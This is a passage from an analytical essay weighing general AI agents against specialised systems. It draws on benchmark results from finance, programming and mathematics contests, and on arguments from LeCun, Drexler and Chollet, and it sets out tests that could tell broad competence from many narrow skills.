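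| Answering a series of questions about company figures (ConvFinQA) | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give F1 scores, which are high only if a system picks out most of the right items and few wrong ones.

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks on which both were tested. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater size may explain this, in which case the result is stronger evidence about the effect of scale than about the value of training on financial text. Some of the tests had also been public for years, so their answers may have been in GPT-4's pretraining data.

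The small models did much better than BloombergGPT. They clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines, names and relations, and clearly lost only on the questions about company figures, which require several steps of arithmetic. So in 2023 a general model had overtaken a large, expensive specialist, but cheap specialists were still the better choice for some routine work.

One of those specialists also illustrates the argument from unforeseen tasks. The name-finding model scored 82.7 after training on financial agreements similar to those in the test, but the same type of model scored 17.2 when its training data came from a general collection. GPT-4 scored a mediocre 36.1, but it was given no examples and nobody had to prepare it for that type of document.

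### OpenAI's two programming systems

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants can earn partial credit by solving easier versions called subtasks. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a system OpenAI prepared for the 2024 contest.

Its engineers started with o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering, and trained it further on programming problems with reinforcement learning. They then hand-designed a procedure for the contest. For each subtask, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs and a set of test inputs. Software grouped the programs that produced identical outputs, ranked the groups with a formula tuned on earlier contests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

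The specialised work improved performance. On Codeforces, which rates competitive programmers much as chess federations rate players, o1 had a rating of 1,673. The extra training raised it to 1,807, and the full procedure raised it to 2,214. At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it around the middle of the field. Submitting 50 candidates at random would have scored about 156.

OpenAI then tested its next general model, o3, which had no hand-designed procedure for programming contests. An early version reached 2,724 on Codeforces, 510 points above o1-ioi. By the usual rating formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−510/400)), a contestant with o3's rating would finish ahead of one with o1-ioi's about 95% of the time. A later version scored 395.64 on the 2024 IOI problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It made 1,024 attempts at each problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 that had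 used the most computation.

The way o3 used that computation supports Sutton's lesson. It often wrote a slow but simple program that was easy to get right, then compared its output with that of the faster program intended for submission. This did part of the job of the engineers' elaborate checking procedure, and o3 had learned to do it through reinforcement learning.

The comparison was not controlled, however. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computation than o1, and the version tested on the IOI problems had more recent training data. The test took place after the contest, although OpenAI checked that the problems were not in the training data. A specialised version of o3 might have scored even higher. The experiment also shows only that learned strategies can replace hand-written ones, not that practice in other subjects made o3 better at programming.

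### From AlphaProof to Gemini

DeepMind went through a similar change at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* describes the two specialised systems the company entered in 2024. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method and trained on millions of problems. It wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry with a language model and a hand-built reasoning engine.

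Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. But AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry specialist, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translation.

In 2025 DeepMind entered a version of Gemini, its general model, in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), using a mode called Deep Think that explores several lines of reasoning at once. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, kept to the time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. But DeepMind had coached this version with extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to consult, and tips on approaching IMO problems (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves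 gold-medal standard*).

OpenAI's entry the same year is better evidence for generality. The South China Morning Post reported that it also solved five of the six problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said that it had not made the model for the IMO and had used only general-purpose techniques, and the model worked without tools or the internet. Two months later, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold level in a contest that AlphaGeometry 2 could not have entered, the world finals of a university programming competition (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*).

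The scores of 28 and 35 come from different exams, so the seven-point gap is a poor measure of progress. Eliminating manual translation and solving the problems faster matter more. Luong and Lockhart wrote that DeepMind was still developing its specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and they expected future agents to combine fluent language with formally checked reasoning.

### General or specialised models in 2026?

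That combination produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

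Claude is a general model that also writes letters and repairs websites, so the proof counts in favour of general models. But Alpöge is an expert, and Claude replaced only the specialised prover. The proof was still checked in Lean, which is highly specialised software. Claude's name also doesn't show how much mathematical training Anthropic gave the version he used.

Other results are harder to classify as general or specialised. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one in November. We can't tell from either credit whether a general model did the work. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores at the 2026 IMO, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu described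 its system as a large language model, which could mean a general assistant or one tuned heavily for olympiads.

Specialisation has succeeded in competitive programming. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a system that Nvidia tuned for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and ran during the 2026 contest, under the human contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. For each problem, the system wrote at least 200 programs in each of five rounds, submitted ten per round and used the marks to guide the next round. At its peak it ran on 760 Nvidia GB300 chips.

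The specialist depended heavily on general models. Nvidia began with its general model Nemotron 3 Ultra and trained it to imitate solutions written by GLM-5.2, a general model from China. On the 2025 problems, with a single attempt at each, GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the marks and the model trained to imitate it earned 59.4%. The live run in 2026 used only Nvidia's system, so it doesn't show what GLM-5.2 would have scored with the same five rounds and the same chips.

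Ficek and colleagues also compared the same model before and after specialisation, as OpenAI had done with o1. The finance and mathematics cases include no such comparison. Specialisation raised the score of Nvidia's small Nemotron model, which uses 3 billion weights at a time, from 21.7% to 48.5% of the marks on the 2025 problems. The untuned Ultra, which uses 55 billion, earned 45.5%. Specialised training can still greatly improve a given starting model. General models overtook specialists in the earlier cases partly because they were bigger or newer.

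### Where answers are hard to check

All of these cases lie in text, code and mathematics, where training material is abundant and answers can be checked. A contest has a judge, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". Nobody can test a company's strategy that definitively, because the results arrive years later, depend partly on luck, and can't be compared with those of the strategy it rejected.

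These cases therefore do little to test Ngo's argument, which was about jobs with scarce data. If anything, general models have done better than his argument required, since he thought specialised training might be enough in fields such as mathematics. The cases support Sutton's lesson more directly, although more computation and more generality usually arrived together, which complicates the evidence.

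These contest wins are also weak evidence about unforeseen tasks. Each contest problem is new, but its format is familiar, and Nvidia had 22,000 old problems to train on. The examples are famous because a general model won, whereas a specialised program that stays in use, as AlphaFold does among biologists, doesn't make the news for it. A firm choosing software for its invoices would also want to know the price per invoice and how often the system makes mistakes, which an olympiad score doesn't measure.

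## Why might specialised systems, or teams of them, win instead?

Some researchers expect specialised systems to stay ahead wherever performance matters most. Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, make the fullest case for this view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people are specialists themselves, that finite resources achieve more when devoted to fewer tasks, and that tasks can interfere with one another when a single network learns them all. They conclude that the same AI shouldn't both predict protein structures and do laundry.

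Other critics do expect AI to become broadly capable, but as a system of many parts in which no single model does everything.

### Are people general?

Many definitions of AGI use people as the example of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues call this circular, because people decide what counts as general by looking at what people can do. Evolution shaped human abilities for survival in the physical world, so walking across a cluttered room feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers beat him comfortably, so Goldfeder and colleagues consider him good at chess only by human standards.

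In December 2025, LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He said on a webcast, quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't imagine the problems that are beyond them.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. A universally intelligent system would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. For Hassabis, a generally intelligent system only has to be able to learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains can do this.

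Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough time or memory, and some arithmetic supports them. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for every list of n yes-or-no inputs has to cover 2ⁿ possible lists. If the rule has no pattern, learning it means memorising 2ⁿ separate answers. With 60 inputs that is about 10¹⁸ answers, roughly a thousand times the number of connections in a human brain even on high estimates. Almost all possible rules have no pattern, so people can learn only a tiny fraction of them.

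But the tasks people care about have structure, and nobody needs to learn a patternless rule with 60 inputs. People also learn many tasks their ancestors never faced, such as flying aircraft or writing software. Neither side denies this, so much of the dispute is about whether "general" is the right word for this ability.

Goldfeder and colleagues warn that a field that takes people as its model may ignore useful tasks beyond human reach. This is a reasonable concern about goals, but a weak argument against general agents. Carlsen's defeats by chess programs show that a specialised program can beat a generalist at one task. But he can also give interviews in a second language and play football, and developers of general agents want that kind of range.

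### The No Free Lunch theorem

The mathematical part of the case for specialised systems relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all learning and search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem.

Suppose a system has learned to sort emails into spam (yes) and not spam (no), and three new emails arrive. The correct answers could form any of eight patterns, from yes-yes-yes to no-no-no. If the system guesses yes-yes-no, each of its three answers is correct in four of those patterns, so it averages 1.5 correct answers across all eight. Any other guess has the same average. The emails the system has already seen don't help, since all eight patterns are logically compatible with them.

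A method can therefore beat chance only if it makes assumptions that suit the problem. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no single system can be best at everything and that a specialised system wins because it fits its target.

The usual reply is that the world has regularities, so real problems are not spread evenly over all patterns and some guesses do better than others. Suppose the three emails come from a known spammer, so yes-yes-yes is correct half the time and the other seven patterns share the remaining half equally. Guessing yes-yes-yes now gets about 2.14 emails right on average, and guessing no-no-no gets about 0.86.

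The theorem also applies to specialised systems, so a dedicated spam filter averages 1.5 over the eight patterns too. Any system needs assumptions that fit its tasks, but the theorem doesn't determine how many tasks can share the same assumptions. Emails, invoices and web forms share a language, and people write all of them for recognisable purposes, so one model might suit all three. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it will meet. The theorem rules out universal intelligence but not a general agent, which would specialise in the things people want done, a minute fraction of all possible problems.

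### Finite capacity and interference

Goldfeder and colleagues make a second, better argument, which is separate from the theorem although they present it as a restatement. A system has finite energy or computation. If it divides this among infinitely many tasks, each task's share falls to zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set should do better. They find the same trade-off in ecology, where a generalist organism carries traits for several habitats but lacks the ideal combination for any.

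Developers are only trying to cover a finite number of tasks, so the finite case matters more. Suppose a network has capacity B, uses S of it for skills that all its tasks share, and divides the rest equally among N tasks. Each task gets (B − S)/N. If B is 100 and S is 40, a network with one task can devote 60 units to it, while a network with twenty tasks can devote 3 to each. The specialist always has more capacity for its task, but the extra helps only if the task can use it. Three units may be plenty for filling in expense forms, while predicting protein shapes might benefit from all 60.

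Breadth also makes planning harder. In the worst case, the work needed to find a plan grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer can solve large problems. A specialised agent can avoid many of these cases by accepting only certain environments and goals. A general agent has to accept a wider range, though it can still use the structure in each problem.

Joint training can also make a network worse at a task. Suppose raising one weight slightly would reduce the error on task A by 1 unit and increase the error on task B by 3 units. Training on both tasks lowers the weight, because that reduces the total error, and the network gets worse at A. In general, if g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two errors (the directions in which each error rises fastest), a small training step of size η changes the error on A by about

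−η(g_A·g_A + g_A·g_B)

The error on A rises when the tasks conflict so strongly that the second term is negative and outweighs the first. Something like this probably happened with Gato on Atari games. A larger network has more ways to satisfy both tasks.

Many large models reduce the conflict by routing, in which a small part of the network selects which of several blocks of weights will process each token. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an acknowledgement that shared weights have limits and that these models do best through internal specialisation. They may well be right about the engineering, but the developer still trains all the blocks together and releases them as one model. That model can book a train and then debug a program, which makes it a general agent by any ordinary definition.

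### AlphaFold, and a generalist that uses it

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is the best example of what focus can achieve. DeepMind designed the network for this problem and trained it on shapes that laboratories had already worked out. The network compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch when the protein folds, and the network uses such clues to work out the shape. Hassabis, LeCun's opponent in the dispute over generality, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

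Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's bitter lesson but distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. They argue that as computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein system, but the system will still gain from working only on proteins. They expect a model that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to lose to a protein specialist unless it specialises internally. AlphaFold's success doesn't test this prediction. That would require comparing a specialist with a general model given the same protein data and a similar amount of computation for that task.

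A general agent can be useful to a biologist without beating AlphaFold at predicting protein structures. It can read the literature, choose a promising protein, send the sequence to AlphaFold and explain the result, including which parts of the prediction are uncertain. The agent can leave the prediction itself to AlphaFold, which can't do the other steps. This works only if somebody has built the specialised tool and the agent recognises when to use it.

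Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on one task) is another way to combine general and specialised systems. Nvidia's system for the programming olympiad was a fine-tuned general model, so its developers didn't have to teach it English or basic programming from scratch. If a company can turn a general model into a good specialist in a few days, both sides of the dispute can cite the result as support for their view.

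Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest specialised systems available and, where necessary, combining them through deliberately engineered coordination. The remaining dispute is whether the coordinator should itself be a general agent.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't do. It doesn't need to have all these skills at once, and they measure progress by how fast it acquires a new one.

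They argue that a good definition of the goal must be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that the popular definitions of AGI fail this test. OpenAI's definition refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Checking this would mean testing a system on a list of jobs that never stops growing. They argue that speed of learning gives researchers something definite to measure.

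A score for SAI needs a target level of skill as well as a speed of adaptation. Suppose one system matches a radiologist after studying 1,000 X-rays and then stops improving, while another needs 50,000 but becomes much better than any radiologist. The first adapts faster, but only the second reaches the superhuman level that SAI requires. Researchers would also have to choose which tasks to include. Goldfeder and colleagues limit SAI to tasks with "utility" but don't define the term. Researchers could test a sample of useful tasks, but they could test OpenAI's definition the same way.

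SAI is also a very general goal. A system that could learn to beat people at anything they do would impress most supporters of AGI, and it would need broad knowledge to learn so fast. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest building that knowledge with self-supervised learning, in which a model learns without human labels by predicting hidden parts of its data. They also favour world models that predict a compact summary of what will happen, because predicting every pixel wastes effort on irrelevant detail.

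They doubt that present language models are the right starting point. Following LeCun, they argue that a small chance of error in each token compounds over a long answer, as it does over the steps of a long task. If each line of a 17-million-line proof had a one-in-a-million chance of error and nothing corrected the mistakes, the proof would be flawless about once in 24 million attempts. As Williams reported, Alpöge and Claude nevertheless produced a proof of that length for the Riemann hypothesis. Errors didn't have to accumulate, because Lean rejects faulty steps.

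There is already some evidence that a general model can adapt quickly. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal. But the model adapted within a single attempt, and SAI would need lasting skills. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, thinks that models' reasoning keeps getting more general but that they still cannot learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *DeepMind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

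### The cost of a large model

Even if a general model can do a job as well as a specialised one, it may cost too much. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argue that agents mostly use language models for a few narrow, repetitive tasks. A firm that processes invoices might ask a model thousands of times a day to find the supplier, date and amount and return them in a fixed format. If it uses a general model, the firm pays for abilities this task doesn't need, then writes long instructions to keep the model from using them.

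Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that runs fast enough for a single user on a consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights. They estimate that running a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. A developer can also fine-tune the smaller model in a few hours of computation on graphics chips, and can train it to use only the output format that the surrounding software expects.

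They describe how a firm could switch to small models. It records the requests its agent sends to the large model and the replies, removes private information, and groups similar requests. For each common group, it chooses a small model and fine-tunes it, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The small model may learn by imitating the replies of the large model it will replace on those requests.

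Both this paper and *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey with a similar message, keep a role for large models. The survey makes small models the default and reserves large ones for the hardest cases, such as reasoning over many steps or judgements that affect safety. Suppose a call to the small model costs 1 unit and a call to the large one costs 20. If the small model tries every request and passes on 10% of them, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 units, which is 85% less than sending every request to the large model. If it passes on half, the average is 11. The system also needs a reliable way to identify hard requests, because a small model may give a wrong answer without any sign that it is wrong.

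Mistakes can cost more than computation. If the large model costs 2p more per call and each mistake costs £2 in staff time to correct, the small model is no longer cheaper once it makes one more mistake per hundred calls than the large one.

Belcak and colleagues discuss two more objections. The first is that larger models tend to beat smaller ones of the same generation, even on narrow language tasks. They reply that fine-tuning can close the gap, and that agents can break hard problems into steps simple enough for a small model. The second is economies of scale. A provider with millions of customers can keep its chips busy all day, while a firm with its own small model pays for machines that sit idle at night and for people to maintain them. They concede that "the jury is still out" on this.

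Falling prices make it harder still to justify a custom model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. If a firm spends £20,000 a year on a large general model, a custom model that costs a twentieth as much to run saves £19,000. If the price of equally good general models then falls tenfold, the firm could pay £2,000 a year for one of those instead. The custom model could then save at most £2,000 a year, which might not cover its maintenance.

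A small model can also be general. Belcak and colleagues point to SmolLM2, a family of models with at most 1.7 billion weights that matched 70-billion-weight models from two years earlier on several abilities. Cost is therefore a stronger argument for small models than for specialised ones. A firm with simple, high-volume work might get most of the savings by switching to a cheap general model, without training anything.

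### Services in place of an agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could take the form of Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Developers already use software to build other software. As they automate more of this work, they can create new services faster, until the services together cover nearly every task, including developing new services.

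Suppose a hospital's managers want to shorten waiting times. One service forecasts how many patients will arrive, another proposes staff rotas, and a third checks the rotas against employment law. If no existing service can predict how long each operation will take, development services train one on the hospital's records. The managers compare the plans and choose one. Together, the services can do almost anything the managers ask, although none of them has a long-term goal or an overall picture of the hospital.

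In Drexler's proposal, the process that creates services is what's general. SAI is similar in that the ability to produce a new skill on demand is important in both. Drexler thought a unified agent would add little once such services existed, and that people could test and restrict each service more easily than an agent with broad goals of its own.

Its weakness is that somebody has to divide the work and pass information between the parts. The forecasting service might detect the start of a flu outbreak, but if it outputs only a number of patients, the rota service can't plan for the many nurses who are about to fall ill as well. A single agent with access to all the records could make the connection. Ngo's argument that one feedback signal can shape all the parts of a system to work together applies here too.

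Drexler's proposal describes today's products better than it describes how developers train them. Many products perform bounded tasks for a user who sets the goal, although OpenAI's always-on dots fit this description less well. But companies usually train one broad model and then create a new "service" by giving that model different instructions.

Engineers use the similar term "compound AI system" for a much broader class. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write such a system as

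f(L, C, D)

where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, such as search engines and calculators, and D is the design that connects them. They argue that these systems can do far more than a model alone, because a model invents facts, knows nothing after its training date and can take in only so much text. Search, for instance, supplies recent facts.

By this definition, even one general model with a browser is a compound system. Its advantage over the bare model is good evidence that harnesses help, but not that many learned models work better than one. To test that, researchers would have to vary the number of different models in L while keeping the other components and the total computation fixed.

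### Societies of agents

In 1986 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky proposed in *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many small processes, each too simple to need any thought, which produce intelligence when they join "in certain very special ways" (quoted in Ananthaswamy, 2026, *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*). The recent version of this idea starts with parts that are already capable. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, propose that AGI may arrive through societies of agents, including people, that can do more together than any one model can. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence.

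Bratton and colleagues argue that what looks like one agent is a changing group of parts, including models, tools and stored information. They place the collective intelligence in the rules, procedures and feedback that connect the parts. They say a well-organised group can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter, as Neely (2026) reports in *Agent networks*.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give two main arguments for the social view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. Their historical argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from upgrades to the individual brain. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not need to understand the economy his records helped to run.

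People had to form societies partly because of limits that software doesn't share. A developer can copy a model at will or train a larger one, but nobody can copy an expert's brain or double its size, and an expert's knowledge is lost at death unless someone else learns it. Societies of AI agents may still be the best design, but the human precedent alone gives little reason to expect it.

The other argument comes from experiments on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate in these steps, raising objections, checking claims and reconciling different views. When researchers encouraged this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers also made the style more common.

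These experiments are good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but they do little to show that AI needs many models, because the same model generated every side of the debate. A supporter of the single general agent could cite them just as fairly.

### When is a team one agent?

Suppose a company sets up a planner, a programmer and a reviewer to write software, and all three are copies of the same model with different prompts. Each is a separate agent in the sense that it receives its own observations and chooses its own actions, but the definition of a general agent counts learned models, and here there is only one. If the company swapped the prompts, the copy that was reviewing could plan as well as the old planner did, whereas a specialised system such as AlphaFold couldn't write the program whatever prompt it was given.

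The arrangements in this debate differ mainly in where the specialisation comes from:

| Arrangement | Different learned models | Source of the specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One model with internal routing | One | Blocks of weights that the developer trains together |
| Copies of one model with different prompts | One | Instructions, tools and permissions |
| Versions of one model tuned for different jobs | Several close relatives | Extra training for each job |
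| A general agent that calls AlphaFold | Two | Separate data, design and training |
| Drexler's services | Potentially many | Development of each service for its own task |

Teams of copies count in favour of general models, and tuned versions of one model are a mixed case. Only the last two rows clearly support LeCun's or Drexler's position, but in the fourth row a general agent is still in charge.

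Copies also lack one of the main benefits of a human team, which is that its members make different mistakes. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than one reviewer at three times the cost. Real copies fall somewhere between the two. Giving them different prompts and information can make their errors less alike, but they still share any blind spots left by training. A team of models from different developers might do better for this reason.

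The number of agents can change during a job. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of the task and then combine the results. They think the role matters more than who fills it, just as a court needs a judge but not any particular person. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) goes further and asks whether intelligence could come from systems with no distinct agents, only continuous interaction among their parts.

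When comparing general and specialised AI, it is more useful to count different trained models than agents. OpenAI's o3 made 1,024 attempts at each olympiad problem, and its score would be the same whether these were described as 1,024 agents or as one model trying repeatedly. A fair test of a team would check whether it still did better than a single copy of the model with the same tools and total computation.

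## What evidence would tell broad competence from many narrow skills?

A single model could seem broadly competent when it has thousands of separate skills, each tied to situations that came up in training. High scores on familiar tests don't rule this out, because the difference would show only when the agent met something new.

### The two hypotheses

Under the broad-competence hypothesis, training has given the agent skills that work almost anywhere, such as learning what a screen's controls do, following a plan, and checking whether an action had the expected effect. The agent can combine these skills in an environment it has never encountered.

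Under the narrow-skills hypothesis, the agent has learned many procedures that each fit one kind of situation. It might have one for returning a purchase, another for moving a calendar entry and another for fixing a failed software test. It does well where one of these procedures fits and badly elsewhere.

| Evidence | If competence is broad | If skills are many and narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out environments | Scores fall a little | Scores collapse, except where an environment resembles training |
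| Removing one domain from training | The agent can still do most tasks in that domain | Scores there fall to about the level of a model with no agent training |
| A changed interface for a familiar task | A small drop and a quick recovery | A large drop |
| Learning speed in a new environment | A few attempts, as for people | Very many attempts, or no learning at all |
| Correlations between tests | Agents that do well on one test do well on unrelated ones | Scores on two tests rise together only if training covered both |

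Real agents probably lie between these extremes. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a scale that helps to place them. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, such as sorting new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers didn't foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered, and in 2019 Chollet thought only living things could do this. An agent with many narrow skills has local generalisation on a very large number of tasks.

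A result on held-out environments means little unless the developer states how much they differ from the training environments. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed standard for describing this difference. One research team calls its agent generalisable because it can pick up and place objects in various indoor settings, another because its agent can also work outdoors, and a third because its agent can use websites for travel and shopping. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers place each claim in a hierarchy of domains and tasks, such as "web, travel, ticket booking".

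Removing a domain from training is the best controlled of the five tests, because everything else about the agent stays the same. It is also expensive, and only the developer can do it. The removal is incomplete if the pretraining text still describes the domain. For example, a model that has never operated a spreadsheet has still been trained on thousands of pages about spreadsheets.

Changing the interface takes much less work. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a developer fine-tunes an agent on the website of one airline, Delta, and then tests it on the website of another, Frontier, which has different pricing, seat selection and payment steps. The task is the same, so a large drop in performance would suggest that the agent had learned Delta's website more than how to book flights. A tester can do something similar in an afternoon by renaming a site's buttons and moving them around.

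Correlations between test scores are the weakest of the five kinds of evidence. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain it. If the benchmark scores of AI models also share a general factor, the cause could be the size of developers' budgets. A developer with a large budget usually trains on more programming, mathematics and office work, so thousands of narrow skills could all improve together.

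### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agents A and B both average 70% on ten familiar test suites. On ten held-out suites, A scores 62% and B scores 15%.

A simple model shows why the familiar average couldn't reveal the difference. Let general skills solve a share g of the tasks in any suite, and let practice solve a share s of the tasks that remain in a familiar one. Then:

familiar score = g + (1 − g)s

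This is one equation with two unknowns. Any value of g from 0 to 70% gives a familiar score of 70% with a suitable s. Adding ten more familiar suites would measure the total more precisely without separating its parts. In a held-out suite s is zero, so the score is an estimate of g, and s follows from the equation:

| | Familiar average | Held-out average (g) | Share of remaining tasks solved by practice (s) |
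|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 62% | 21% |
| Agent B | 70% | 15% | 65% |

The model also predicts that removing spreadsheets from training would lower A's spreadsheet score from 70% to about 62%, and B's to about 15%.

The estimate assumes that the familiar and held-out suites are equally hard, which a tester can check by giving both sets to people. If people average 90% on each, difficulty doesn't explain B's drop. The tester should also look at each suite's score, because B's 15% average could come from two suites at 60% that happen to resemble its training and eight at about 4%, as the narrow-skills hypothesis predicts. With only one held-out suite, a single obstacle such as an unusual date picker could have caused the whole drop.

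The size of the drop isn't enough on its own either, because an agent that scores 20% on both sets has no drop but isn't competent.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

Chollet objects to measuring skill because a developer can produce as much of it as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer the same about a network trained only on chess, such as AlphaZero's. He concludes that a single task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of other tasks.

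He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Four things enter into it: the scope of tasks considered, how far the test situations differ from what the system has practised (generalisation difficulty), what the system knew at the start (priors), and how much practice it had (experience). In a much simplified form:

efficiency ≈ skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

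Suppose two systems reach the same level at a newly invented card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the faster learner is far more intelligent by this measure. If the faster learner's developer had built in an expert's notes on the game, those notes would count as priors and much of its advantage would disappear.

A language model's priors are hard to measure. If its trillions of words of pretraining count as experience, it learns any task very inefficiently. If they don't, it can look efficient just because it has already read about the task. Chollet tries to avoid the problem by choosing tasks on which pretraining helps little. He designed the puzzles in his original ARC test to need only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as a basic sense of objects and number.

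The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a practical version of the measure for games whose rules the player has to discover. For each level, it compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people take. If people need 40 actions and the agent needs 160, its efficiency is 25%. The count includes actions taken to explore as well as those taken to carry out a plan, so clicking at random until something works lowers an agent's efficiency. The winner of the preview contest completed 18 levels but used about 256,000 actions, and it scored 12.58%.

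Not everyone accepts the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, includes the objection that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning, although efficient learning is a sign of it. A sign is enough here, because the broad-competence hypothesis predicts fast learning in unfamiliar environments, whether or not that counts as intelligence.

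For some decisions, learning speed hardly matters. Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the only goal is to do the task. A firm that wants its invoices processed has no reason to care how much practice the agent needed. Learning speed would matter to the firm if its suppliers changed their invoice formats every month.

### What spoils a test

Leaked questions are the simplest problem. If 30% of a test's questions were in the training data, and the agent correctly answers all of those and 40% of the others, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58%, and the tester sees only that total. The tester could reveal the gap between 58% and 40% by writing new questions in the same way after the model's training has ended. Keeping questions private makes a leak less likely.

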